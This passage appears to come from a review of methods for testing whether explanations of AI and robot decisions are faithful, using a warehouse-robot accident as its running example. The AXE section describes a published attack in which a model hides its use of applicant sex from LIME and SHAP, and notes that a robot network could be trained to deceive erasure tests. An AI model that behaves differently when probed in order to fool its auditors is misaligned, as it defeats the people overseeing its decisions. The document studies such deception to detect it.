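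In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) took these scores from research on text and adapted them to robot navigation. Their simulated agents followed written instructions through photorealistic buildings, choosing the next location at each step. Six explanation methods rated how much each word of the instruction had contributed to a choice.

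The agent's memory complicates the test. If an evaluator erases "living" from "living room" only at the agent's second step, the network has already processed the word at the first step, and its internal state may still contain the information. Chen and colleagues therefore erased the words from the beginning and forced the agent along its original route, so that its cameras showed the same views. They compared the probabilities only at the step in question, and checked whether the agent would have chosen differently there.

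One of the methods was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each word as the instruction goes from blank to complete. In buildings that were new to the agents, erasing the four words it rated highest changed one agent's choice in 48.1% of steps, compared with 28.7% for the four words with the highest attention weights. Integrated Gradients also did better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.34 against 0.19, where higher is better) and sufficiency (0.21 against 0.35, where lower is better).

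The study also supports the case against human labels. Erasing the words that people had marked as important at each step changed the same agent's choice in 36.7% of steps, while erasing an equal number of words picked by Integrated Gradients changed it in 49.1%. Keeping only the human-marked words preserved about 60% of the choices, so the agent's reasons overlapped only partly with the annotators'.

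The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the instruction was erased. Four words were 13% of a typical instruction. In a second dataset with longer instructions, Chen and colleagues erased 23%, and the figure for Integrated Gradients rose from 48.1% to 73.4%. They did not report the effect of erasing words at random, so some of the choices may have changed because the sentence was damaged, regardless of which words were erased.

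### Inputs the network has never seen

Damage of this kind is the main objection to removing inputs, and it is more serious for images. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests vision-language-action models by covering the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background with solid black or a coarse mosaic, and averaging the effects. A black rectangle in a camera image, like the hole left by deleting a worker from a laser scan, is probably missing from the network's training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the network's response to such an input is extrapolation. It cites work by Hooker and others which found that an explanation can appear faithful only because the network performs badly on unfamiliar inputs.

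An engineer can estimate how much the black patch itself affects the decision by blacking out something irrelevant. Blacking out the pedestrian lowered the probability of stopping from 0.90 to 0.30. Suppose that blacking out an equally large patch of bare floor lowers it to 0.40. The black patch could then account for 0.50 of the 0.60 drop, and the pedestrian might contribute as little as 0.10.

The method of erasure also affects the result. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) scored the risk from each pedestrian in a driving scene by masking that pedestrian and measuring the network's confidence in "Go". The network used partial convolutions, which are layers that handle masked areas. When the researchers instead painted over each pedestrian by hand in the same scene and ran the network without those layers, every pedestrian's risk score was lower.

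One remedy is to fill the erased area with something realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can paint in a plausible background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) requires that a filling remove the original information and leave an image that resembles those the network was trained on. These requirements can conflict. In the paper's example, a classifier relies on snow in the background, and a generator used to replace that background paints more snow. Similarly, if a warehouse robot stopped for yellow floor markings, the generator would probably paint them back in. The generator is also a second model whose output someone has to check.

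Another remedy, used in *F-Fidelity* (2024), is to train the network further on inputs with random parts missing, so that it gets used to gaps. When scoring an explanation, the method then never removes a larger share of the input than it removed in that training. The disadvantage for an investigator is that the score describes the retrained network, not the original one involved in the accident.

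A manufacturer could avoid this by including erased images in the original training, as *DROID* (2021) did for a model of driver behaviour. If a driver kept going past a pedestrian, the researchers could delete the pedestrian and safely assume that the driver would still have kept going. They could not do the same when the driver had stopped, because they would have needed to know whether the deleted object caused the stop, and nobody had labelled the causes.

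Robot engineers can also remove the object itself, as *LIBERO-PRO* did with the salad dressing, and let the camera record the real or simulated scene without it. This gives a natural image with nothing painted in, which researchers working with collections of photographs can't get this way. The method works well for comparing explanation methods before a robot goes on sale. To use it after an accident, the engineer would have to rebuild the scene closely enough for the robot to repeat its original action.

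### Predicting from other logged cases

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), a method that uses only cases that really occurred, without altering their inputs. It applies to explanations that rate the importance of each input for a single decision, as LIME and SHAP do. An explanation scores well if the inputs it rates highest are enough to predict what the model did.

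They start from three principles. Under *local contextualization*, an explanation should depend on the case, so a score should not compare every explanation with one fixed answer. Under *model relativism*, an explanation should also depend on the model. Many earlier scores don't meet this requirement. If a linear model gives its two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, those scores accept any explanation that puts the inputs in the right order with the right signs. The same explanation would get the same marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01. Under the third principle, *on-manifold evaluation*, a score should not depend on how the model behaves with inputs outside the "manifold", the set of inputs that occur in practice.

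For each logged case, AXE follows these steps:

1. Take the *n* inputs that the explanation rates as most important, whether they count for or against the action.
2. Ignore all the other inputs.
3. Find the *k* logged cases with the most similar values for those *n* inputs.
4. Predict the action that the model took in most of them.
5. Compare the prediction with what the model did in this case.

The score is the share of correct predictions. A user who doesn't want to choose *n* can repeat the calculation for every possible *n* and take the area under the resulting curve. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's own action, whether or not that action was right, so a model that makes mistakes can still have good explanations.

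Here are eight logged cycles from the warehouse robot, with the distance to the nearest person and the battery level.

| Distance (m) | Battery (%) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | Stop |
| 1.2 | 55 | Stop |
| 1.5 | 71 | Stop |
| 1.9 | 40 | Stop |
| 2.4 | 78 | Continue |
| 3.0 | 53 | Continue |
| 3.6 | 69 | Continue |
| 4.1 | 42 | Continue |

Suppose one explanation for the stop at 1.5 metres is the distance and another is the battery level. The three other cycles with the closest distances were at 1.2, 1.9 and 0.8 metres. The robot stopped in all three, so the prediction is "stop", which is right. The three battery levels closest to 71% are 69%, 78% and 80%. The robot continued in two of those cycles, so the prediction is "continue", which is wrong.

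Distance correctly predicts the action in seven of the eight cycles, missing the one at 2.4 metres, which is just beyond the stopping range. Battery level predicts none, because for each cycle in this small table, another cycle with nearly the same battery level has the opposite action. In a large log with as many stops as continuations, an irrelevant input would score about 0.5.

These figures exclude each cycle from its own neighbours. Rawal and colleagues do not mention this step in their published algorithm. Without it, the battery's result would rise from none to four out of eight, and with *k* = 1 every explanation would get a perfect score.

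### How AXE compares with earlier scores

Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two scores that, like comprehensiveness, depend on altering inputs. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the model's output changes, on average, after small changes to the inputs that an explanation rates highest. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same for the inputs rated lowest, so a smaller change is better.

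PGI can miss an important input when the nudge is too small. If the warehouse robot stops for anyone within 2 metres, moving a person from 1.5 to 1.6 metres away doesn't change its decision, so PGI would be 0 for distance as well as for the battery. In a synthetic test where one of two inputs decided everything, PGI did not distinguish between them until the nudges were so large that many of the altered cases were unrealistic. AXE scored the explanation that named the right input at about 1.0 and the other at about 0.5, for every number of neighbours tried.

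They also show mathematically that scores based on altered inputs can favour particular explainers. With a suitable choice of nudges and error measure, the explanation with the best possible score is the one that LIME or SHAP produces. On a standard benchmark of four datasets, PGI and PGU ranked randomly generated explanations particularly highly.

A lender could deliberately mislead an explainer by building a model that decides by the applicant's sex but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then names a harmless feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues recreated a published attack of this kind with credit and criminal-justice data, in ten combinations of dataset, target explainer and number of decoy features. A good score should rate explanations that name the protected feature above those that name a decoy. AXE did so in all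 ten combinations, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven.

AXE scored the honest explanations well above the decoys, at 0.955 to 1.000 compared with no more than 0.765. But these models used only one feature to decide, which is the easiest case for a method that predicts from the top-rated feature. A real network that combined a dozen inputs would be a harder test.

The attack is also relevant to robots. An image with parts erased is easy to recognise as artificial, so a manufacturer could in principle train a network to respond harmlessly to black patches. The comprehensiveness score would then be misleading, but a score based on the robot's ordinary logged behaviour would not be affected.

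### Using AXE on a robot's log

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tables of data such as credit records, not on robots. A robot's log of distances, speeds and risks is also a table, so an engineer could try AXE on it. Camera images are much less suitable, because two images with similar pixel values can show different scenes.

Unlike credit records, a robot's log covers ten cycles a second, so the battery level and the action hardly change from one cycle to the next. A cycle's nearest neighbours by battery level would therefore often be the cycles just before and after it, in which the robot was doing the same thing. Battery level would then score close to 1 even if it had no influence on the decision. To avoid this, an engineer should use at most one cycle from each encounter with a person. The sample should also include similar numbers of stops and continuations, since otherwise a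 prediction of "continue" would nearly always be right.

Units can also distort the result when *n* is more than 1. If an explanation names both distance and battery, and the program compares raw numbers, a difference of 10 percentage points counts for more than a difference of 3 metres. For the stop at 1.5 metres, the three nearest neighbours would again be the ones closest in battery level, and the prediction would be wrong even though the explanation included the right input. Rescaling both inputs to a common range reduces the problem.

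A more basic limitation is that an input can predict an action without causing it. Suppose the aisle lights come on whenever a worker walks in. Image brightness would then predict the robot's stops almost as well as the distance, and an explanation that named brightness would get a high AXE score. An engineer could test whether brightness causes the stops by switching on the lights in an empty aisle, but the log may contain no such case.

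AXE receives only the inputs, the model's outputs and the explanations. If a network that used brightness and a network that used distance acted identically in every logged cycle, AXE would give any explanation the same score for both. Rawal and colleagues accordingly say in their 2026 paper that AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set that make different predictions. AXE could not distinguish the network that stops for a human shape from the one that stops for a vest until someone appeared without a vest.

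*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes a related test that uses the size of each effect as well as the ranking. Suppose the robot's average probability of stopping is 0.40, and an explanation method reports that a distance of 1.5 metres typically adds 0.45 and a battery level of 71% adds nothing. The sum is 0.85, close to the network's probability of 0.90. Repeating this for cases new to the method shows how much of the network's behaviour its explanations can reproduce.

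Their tests on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs confirm that related inputs are a problem, because which explanation method scored best depended entirely on whether the inputs varied independently. A robot's inputs rarely do, since speed is usually lower and risk higher when a person is nearby. Simply adding up the inputs' separate effects also can't represent a rule such as stopping only if a person is both close and approaching.

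### Predicting behaviour in new situations

People who understand why a robot acts as it does should be able to predict what it will do next. Researchers call this test simulatability. Early studies used human volunteers, and more recent ones use a language model as the evaluator because it is much cheaper.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind around Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game resembling Minecraft. They trained three game-playing agents with different rewards: one for finding diamonds, one for collecting as many items as possible, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about particular moments in a game, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or when it will sleep. General knowledge of the game is not enough to answer them, because two agents can take the same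 action in the same state for different reasons.

A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state of the game, and the action the agent should take if the claim is true. A program makes each change and runs the agent. The score is the share of predictions that come true. In the warehouse, the claim might be that the robot stopped because a person was within 2 metres. The prediction would be that the robot continues if the person is 3 metres away, and the program would test this by moving the person to that distance and running the robot's own software.

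Kim and colleagues also developed FAX, a system that writes explanations and checks them before anyone reads them. A language model drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP and splits it into separate claims. It then tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the agent, up to three times per claim. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and marks the rest as uncertain or leaves them out.

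| Way of producing the explanation | Share of predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FAX without the checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of checks | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The explanations written without checks were plausible but not faithful. They were almost perfectly fluent, yet fewer than one in five of the predictions drawn from them came true. Asking the model to reflect on its draft made no real difference. In a separate run, the researchers scored the same drafts with and without the checks, and FAX outperformed reflection by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

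Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues warn against treating the score of 0.46 as the proportion of true statements, because the evaluator also makes mistakes, such as proposing an unclear change to the game. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the next best method scored 0.17. No people took part, so nobody knows whether the explanations would help a human investigator.

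A more serious caveat is that the test questions depend on the explanation being scored. "The robot stops if a person is within 2 metres" leads to five easy questions. An account of how the robot weighs distance, speed and direction leads to harder ones, so it could score lower even though it gives an investigator more information. Kim and colleagues therefore also rate how informative each explanation is, and suggest also testing every explanation on the same set of situations.

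FAX has another advantage, because it checks its claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses to score them. If its explanation includes an edit after which the agent slept, the evaluator can propose that edit and be right. In a second experiment, on tables of data, the researchers gave such copied predictions only 0.3 of the normal weight, but the scoring rule they describe for the game has no such discount. They also acknowledge that they gave no rival system the same number of extra runs of the agent as FAX. The gain from 0.20 to 0.46 may therefore partly reflect more access to the agent rather than better reasoning about it.

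### What the evaluator already knew

The second experiment also showed that an evaluator can easily succeed without a faithful explanation. It used three well-known datasets, on diabetes, reoffending and credit, where a random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers it was explaining scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70. Both the language model and the diabetes classifier had learned that high glucose suggests diabetes.

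Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important input. FAX scored 0.71, while the model without access fell to 0.60 according to their tables, or 0.68 according to their text. The same problem would arise with robots. Any evaluator would guess that a warehouse robot stops for people, and could predict most of the robot's actions correctly after reading a false explanation or none.

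The usual correction is to measure how much the explanation improves the evaluator's predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the evaluator predict the model's answer twice, first from the original case and the new question, and then with the explanation added. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation gets credit for only the 4 percentage points.

By this measure, explanations sometimes add nothing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked language models to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour, and used five other models of varying strength as evaluators to predict what would have changed that behaviour. The original explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker evaluators but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific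 claims that were often wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also subtracts a baseline, but it reached the opposite conclusion, that language models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour. It tested frontier models in seven subject areas and took its new situations from naturally occurring cases. Both results may be right, since a model could explain its routine answers well but not its mistakes, which are most of what accident investigators deal with.

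Subtracting a baseline doesn't guarantee that the evaluator used the explanation as intended. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as evaluators can bypass the explanation. A fixed set of unexpected situations, such as a mannequin in the aisle or a person lying on the floor, would make this harder, because general knowledge of robots is a poor guide to what this robot will do in them.

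### Matching the score to the record

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the robot recorded and whether the evaluator can run its software.

| What the evaluator has | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs and the original software | Removing inputs | The network reacts to the gap |
| Many logged cycles with named values, but no software | AXE | A related input gets credit for the action |
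| Written reasons, and software that can run in new situations | Predicting behaviour from the explanation | Easy tests, or an evaluator that guesses well |

Removing inputs is the most direct choice for a robot that steers by camera, because it tests what the network responds to. AXE suits a robot with a log like TRACE's, which records a distance, a risk and an action for each cycle. It is also the only one of the three methods that an injured worker's expert could use without the manufacturer's software, if the manufacturer handed over enough of the log. Predicting behaviour suits vision-language-action models that write their reasons as sentences, since a sentence has no importance ratings for AXE to use. This method requires a simulator in which an engineer can change the scene.

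Some records contain too little data for any of these methods. A DSSAD recording of a single collision has too few comparable cases for AXE. Without the driving software, investigators cannot remove an object and rerun the decision, or find out what the vehicle would have done in another situation. They would need logs from many other drives, or access to the software.

An engineer with both a log and the software can save work by combining methods. Running AXE on thousands of cycles is quick and might show that distance, brightness and speed all predict the stops. For the stop under investigation, the engineer can then alter those three inputs one at a time and in pairs. This second step is necessary even when an explanation method has a high average score, because a method that is right about 95% of ordinary stops may be wrong about the one that hurt someone.

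## Testing the explanation scores

Comprehensiveness, AXE and simulatability are all used in place of a known answer, so an engineer relying on one needs evidence that it scores true explanations higher than false ones. The choice of score matters because different scores can give different results. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) compared two versions of comprehensiveness on networks that classify text. The usual version erases the words that an explanation rates highest. Their version blanks out part of every word's numerical representation, with larger parts for words rated higher. For each of five explanation methods, they measured how often each version scored the method's output above random ratings. DeepLIFT ranked first with the new version and fourth with the usual one.

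### Pairs of true and false explanations

*Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which a score ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan and others proposed it in 2022:

*diagnosticity* = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose an engineer has one faithful and one unfaithful explanation for each of ten stops by the warehouse robot. If comprehensiveness is higher for the faithful explanation in seven of the ten pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.7. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. Ten pairs are too few to show that comprehensiveness does better than chance, since guessing would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. With 100 pairs, guessing would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

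Ties count as failures in this formula. If a score gave both explanations the same mark in six of ten pairs and ranked the other four correctly, its diagnosticity would be 0.4, although it never ranked an unfaithful explanation higher. A result below 0.5 can therefore come from a score that often ranks the unfaithful explanation higher or from one that often produces ties.

Finding the pairs is hard. Chan and others assumed that an explanation method's output is more faithful than random importance ratings. Using that assumption, Zhao and Aletras measured an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for the usual comprehensiveness score and 0.349 for the usual sufficiency score. Their own versions reached 0.529 and 0.462. Ties may explain some of the low values, because the formulas treat any rise in the network's confidence after an erasure as no change. The explanation methods may also have been poor,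 in which case the random ratings could sometimes have deserved the better score.

Rejecting random ratings is an easy test for an explanation score. Random ratings might attribute a robot's stop to a patch of ceiling, which an investigator is unlikely to believe. A plausible but false explanation is more dangerous, such as "a worker was ahead" when a watchdog cut the motors, and a score that rejects random ratings might still accept it.

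### Editing a model so that its reason is known

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaces the random explanations with plausible ones. Its method, causal diagnosticity, changes a fact in two copies of a language model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. For example, it changes the capital of France to Berlin in one copy and to London in the other. Both copies then answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second. A score applied to the first copy should therefore be higher for the Berlin explanation than for the London one.

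In the main experiments, the researchers made these changes by adding the new facts to the model's prompt. They constructed the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the altered fact. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects in a category and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning. One counting question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The normal answer is two, and a copy that treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture gives the same answer.

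The table gives the diagnosticity of seven scores, first for the model Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP has two rows because it works on explanations written either before or after the answer.

| Score | What it tests | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
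| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether an error in the reasoning changes the answer | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
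| CC-SHAP, before the answer | Whether the same input words influence explanation and answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | The same | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
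| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A score that works well on one model may fail on another. On fact-checking, the filler-tokens score ranked 82% of the pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that early answering varies similarly between models because it uses unfinished sentences, which may be so unlike normal text that the model reacts to their strangeness. A model can react in the same way to a black patch in a camera image.

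Paraphrasing was the most consistent score. The paper states that no score exceeded 0.5 for every model and task, but paraphrasing exceeded it in all eight of its results, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Its best result was 0.609, so an engineer who used it to choose between two explanations would still be wrong about four times in ten.

The near-zero results for simulatability probably come from ties. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a second model that reads either one will usually predict that answer. To separate them, the tester would need a new question on which the two copies disagree, such as whether London is the capital of France. The benchmark of game-playing agents changes the situation in this way, so its form of simulatability might do much better. Yes-or-no scores also tie often. With a yes-or-no version of filler tokens, diagnosticity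 for Qwen on fact-checking was 0.008 instead of 0.824.

The answer key can be wrong, because an edit may fail and leave the model relying on what it learned before. The researchers checked whether each edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. This was nearly always true on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The highest figure in the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP, therefore comes from the analogy task, where the answer key is least reliable.

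### Building a setting with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build artificial data in which they can calculate how much each input contributed to a network's output. They start from computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. To find out how much the wings contributed, they remove them, fill in the background behind them and run the network again:

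*true contribution of the wings* = *p*(whole bird) − *p*(bird without wings)

This is the same subtraction as in comprehensiveness, except that the network has already been trained on images of birds with missing parts. The researchers reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, and also turned each outline into a time series of distances from the centre. For tabular data, they trained a network on three numerical inputs divided into 100 levels. An input's true contribution in this case is the change in the output when the input drops by one level.

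The table compares nine explanation methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP. It shows how much each method's ratings overlapped with the true contributions, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the method was not tested on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
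| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (two variants) | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |

No method performed well on every kind of data. Even when the true contributions were known, the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers compared those contributions with the ratings. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but was the best at separating relevant areas from irrelevant ones, with a score of 0.932. Gradient scored 0.500 on that measure, which is no better than chance.

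Gradient's score of 0.980 on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the method's calculation is nearly the same as the one used to find the true contribution. Gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in an input, and the true contribution here is the response to a change of one level in a hundred. Integrated Gradients instead compares the input with a baseline of zero. If the researchers had defined the true contribution as the effect of setting an input to zero, the order might have changed.

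The researchers measure each part's "true" contribution by removing one part at a time. If a worker and a reflection were each enough to stop the robot, both would get a contribution of zero, because the robot would still stop when only one of them was removed.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects that synthetic data lack the complexity of real data, and that a method that explains a simple model correctly may still fail on a complicated one. The "blame problem" is that a bad score may reflect a flaw in the network rather than in the explanation. For example, if a network detects a worker by the worker's shadow, an explanation that correctly names the shadow may be marked wrong.

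Miró-Nicolau and colleagues largely avoid the blame problem because they calculate the true contributions from the network's behaviour, whatever it has learned. They concede the point about complexity and describe their results as complementary to tests in real applications. That seems right to me, because a test with three inputs can give us reason to doubt a method when it is applied to camera images, but passing the test is very little evidence that the method works on them.

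### Planting faults in a robot

Robot researchers often cause a failure on purpose so that they know the correct explanation. For *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) built RoboFail, a dataset of failures, to test a system that explained them. They caused 100 failures in a simulated home and recorded 30 more with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The system turned images, sounds and the robot's state into a written summary. GPT-4 then checked whether each step of the task had succeeded and explained what had gone wrong.

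Human raters found the explanations correct and informative for 86 of the 100 simulated failures and 22 of the 30 real ones (counts calculated from the published percentages). In simulation, the system had the advantage of perfect object detection. When the robot had failed to carry out a sound plan, a language model's correction worked in 79.1% of simulated cases with the explanation and 41.9% without it.

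A person drove the real arm by remote control, imitating a robot. Liu and colleagues could therefore test whether their system explained the failure, but not whether it explained a robot's decision, because no robot software had chosen the movements.

Later work has looked more closely at whether the evidence is enough to identify the cause of a failure. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated arm drop objects by weakening its grip or by making the object heavier or more slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause from the force and gripper readings with an accuracy of 0.986. The best classifier using camera images reached 0.545, compared with 0.347 for always guessing the most common cause. Real images might contain more clues than simulated ones, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load, but an investigator with only this camera's recordings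 would probably have to guess.

They also showed that one test was too easy. On failures to put an object in a container, an image classifier scored 0.998, but only 0.605 on images from new camera angles. One of the planted causes moved the container, so the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture. An explanation system could have scored nearly perfectly on this set the same way, without diagnosing anything.

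Six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, did badly at identifying why objects were dropped. From images alone, the best scored 0.343, below the 0.400 it would have scored by always choosing the most common cause. Some answers depended on the order of the options. One model chose "cannot be determined" 100% of the time when it was listed last, but only 3% to 6% of the time when it was listed first. Four of the six models beat the 0.400 baseline when they received the force data as ten lines of text, scoring 0.457 to 0.543.

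*F4R* (2026) reports much better diagnoses on 80 recordings of tabletop tasks. GPT-5.5 had to name both the earliest step that failed and its cause, and it matched the human annotators on 69 recordings (86%). A second attempt raised the total to 74. The first figure is the relevant one for an accident, where there are no labels to show that the first diagnosis was wrong. The annotators' labels could also be wrong when the recording doesn't show the cause, such as a slippery object.

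*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests the simpler task of judging whether the robot succeeded. It gave 13 detectors 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector correctly identifies. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks in which success depended on fine physical contact.

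They also warn that a detector can learn to recognise traces left by staging a failure. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on failures they made by altering successful runs. In *FailBench*, it scored 0.85 on a set made the same way from one of its training datasets, but between 0.50 and 0.74 on the other sources that contained both failures and successes. Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, answered "failure" to almost everything, which a test set without successes can't reveal. It recognised all 30 of RoboFail's real failures but averaged only 0.51 elsewhere.

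Other benchmarks require more detail. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) includes questions about what went wrong in real recordings and why. Its detector, ViFailback-8B, scored 0.59 in *FailBench*. *LabRobFail* (2026), which covers robots in chemical laboratories, requires the time, type and severity of a failure, and a correction. A system could provide all of these answers without identifying why the robot chose its action.

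### True about the failure, false about the decision

An injected fault gives only partial ground truth. The experimenter knows what made the task fail, but usually not why a neural network chose the action it did. In one of REFLECT's examples, the robot failed to pick up an egg, and the system correctly explained that this was because the fridge was closed. Suppose a robot running its own software made the same mistake, and an explanation system wrote: "The robot reached for the egg because it judged the door to be open, and failed because the door was closed." Here are three ways the robot could have come to reach for the egg.

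| Why the robot reached | Is the account of the failure true? | Is the account of the decision true? |
|---|---|---|
| Its detector had labelled the door as open | Yes | Yes |
| Its plan left out the step of opening the door | Yes | No |
| Its network makes the same reach whether the door is open or closed | Yes | No |

A benchmark that checks only the cause of the failure would give the explanation full marks in all three cases. But the manufacturer would need to make a different repair in each case: a better detector, a corrected plan or more varied training. An engineer could check the detector's log to see whether it had labelled the door as open. To test for the third case, the engineer could run the robot with the door open and then closed, and compare its movements. The arm that grasped at the place where the salad dressing usually stood would probably fail this test.

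Pathak and Krishna had less of this problem because their arm followed a script, so they knew why it made each movement. But the script was the reason for every movement, so there was nothing for an explanation system to find.

### The missing test on robots

Tests on robots have mostly examined the causes of failures. The tests that come closest to identifying a model's own reasons have used other kinds of system.

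| Test | Systems tested | What the testers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosticity with random explanations | Text classifiers | That one explanation in each pair was random |
| Causal diagnosticity | Language models | The fact they had planted, if the edit worked |
| Synthetic contributions | Networks for silhouettes, time series and tabular data | How the output changed when one input changed |
| AXE's test with rigged models | Models for credit and criminal-justice data | The feature that decided the output |
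| Planted failures | Simulated arms, and a real arm under human control | What made the task fail |

An engineer could use experiments that rewrite a robot's reasoning as reference results for testing scores that are easier to compute, such as a check that the text and the movement agree.

Another way would be to give two robots different reasons for the same behaviour. An engineer could train one robot's network to stop for people and the other's to stop for high-visibility vests, then confirm the difference by showing each network a person in ordinary clothes and, separately, an empty vest. Both networks would stop for a worker in a vest, but "it detected a person" would be faithful only to the first and "it detected a vest" only to the second.

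Diagnosticity would then be the share of such stops for which a score ranked the right explanation higher. To test AXE fairly, the engineer would have to include people without vests, or empty vests, in the log.
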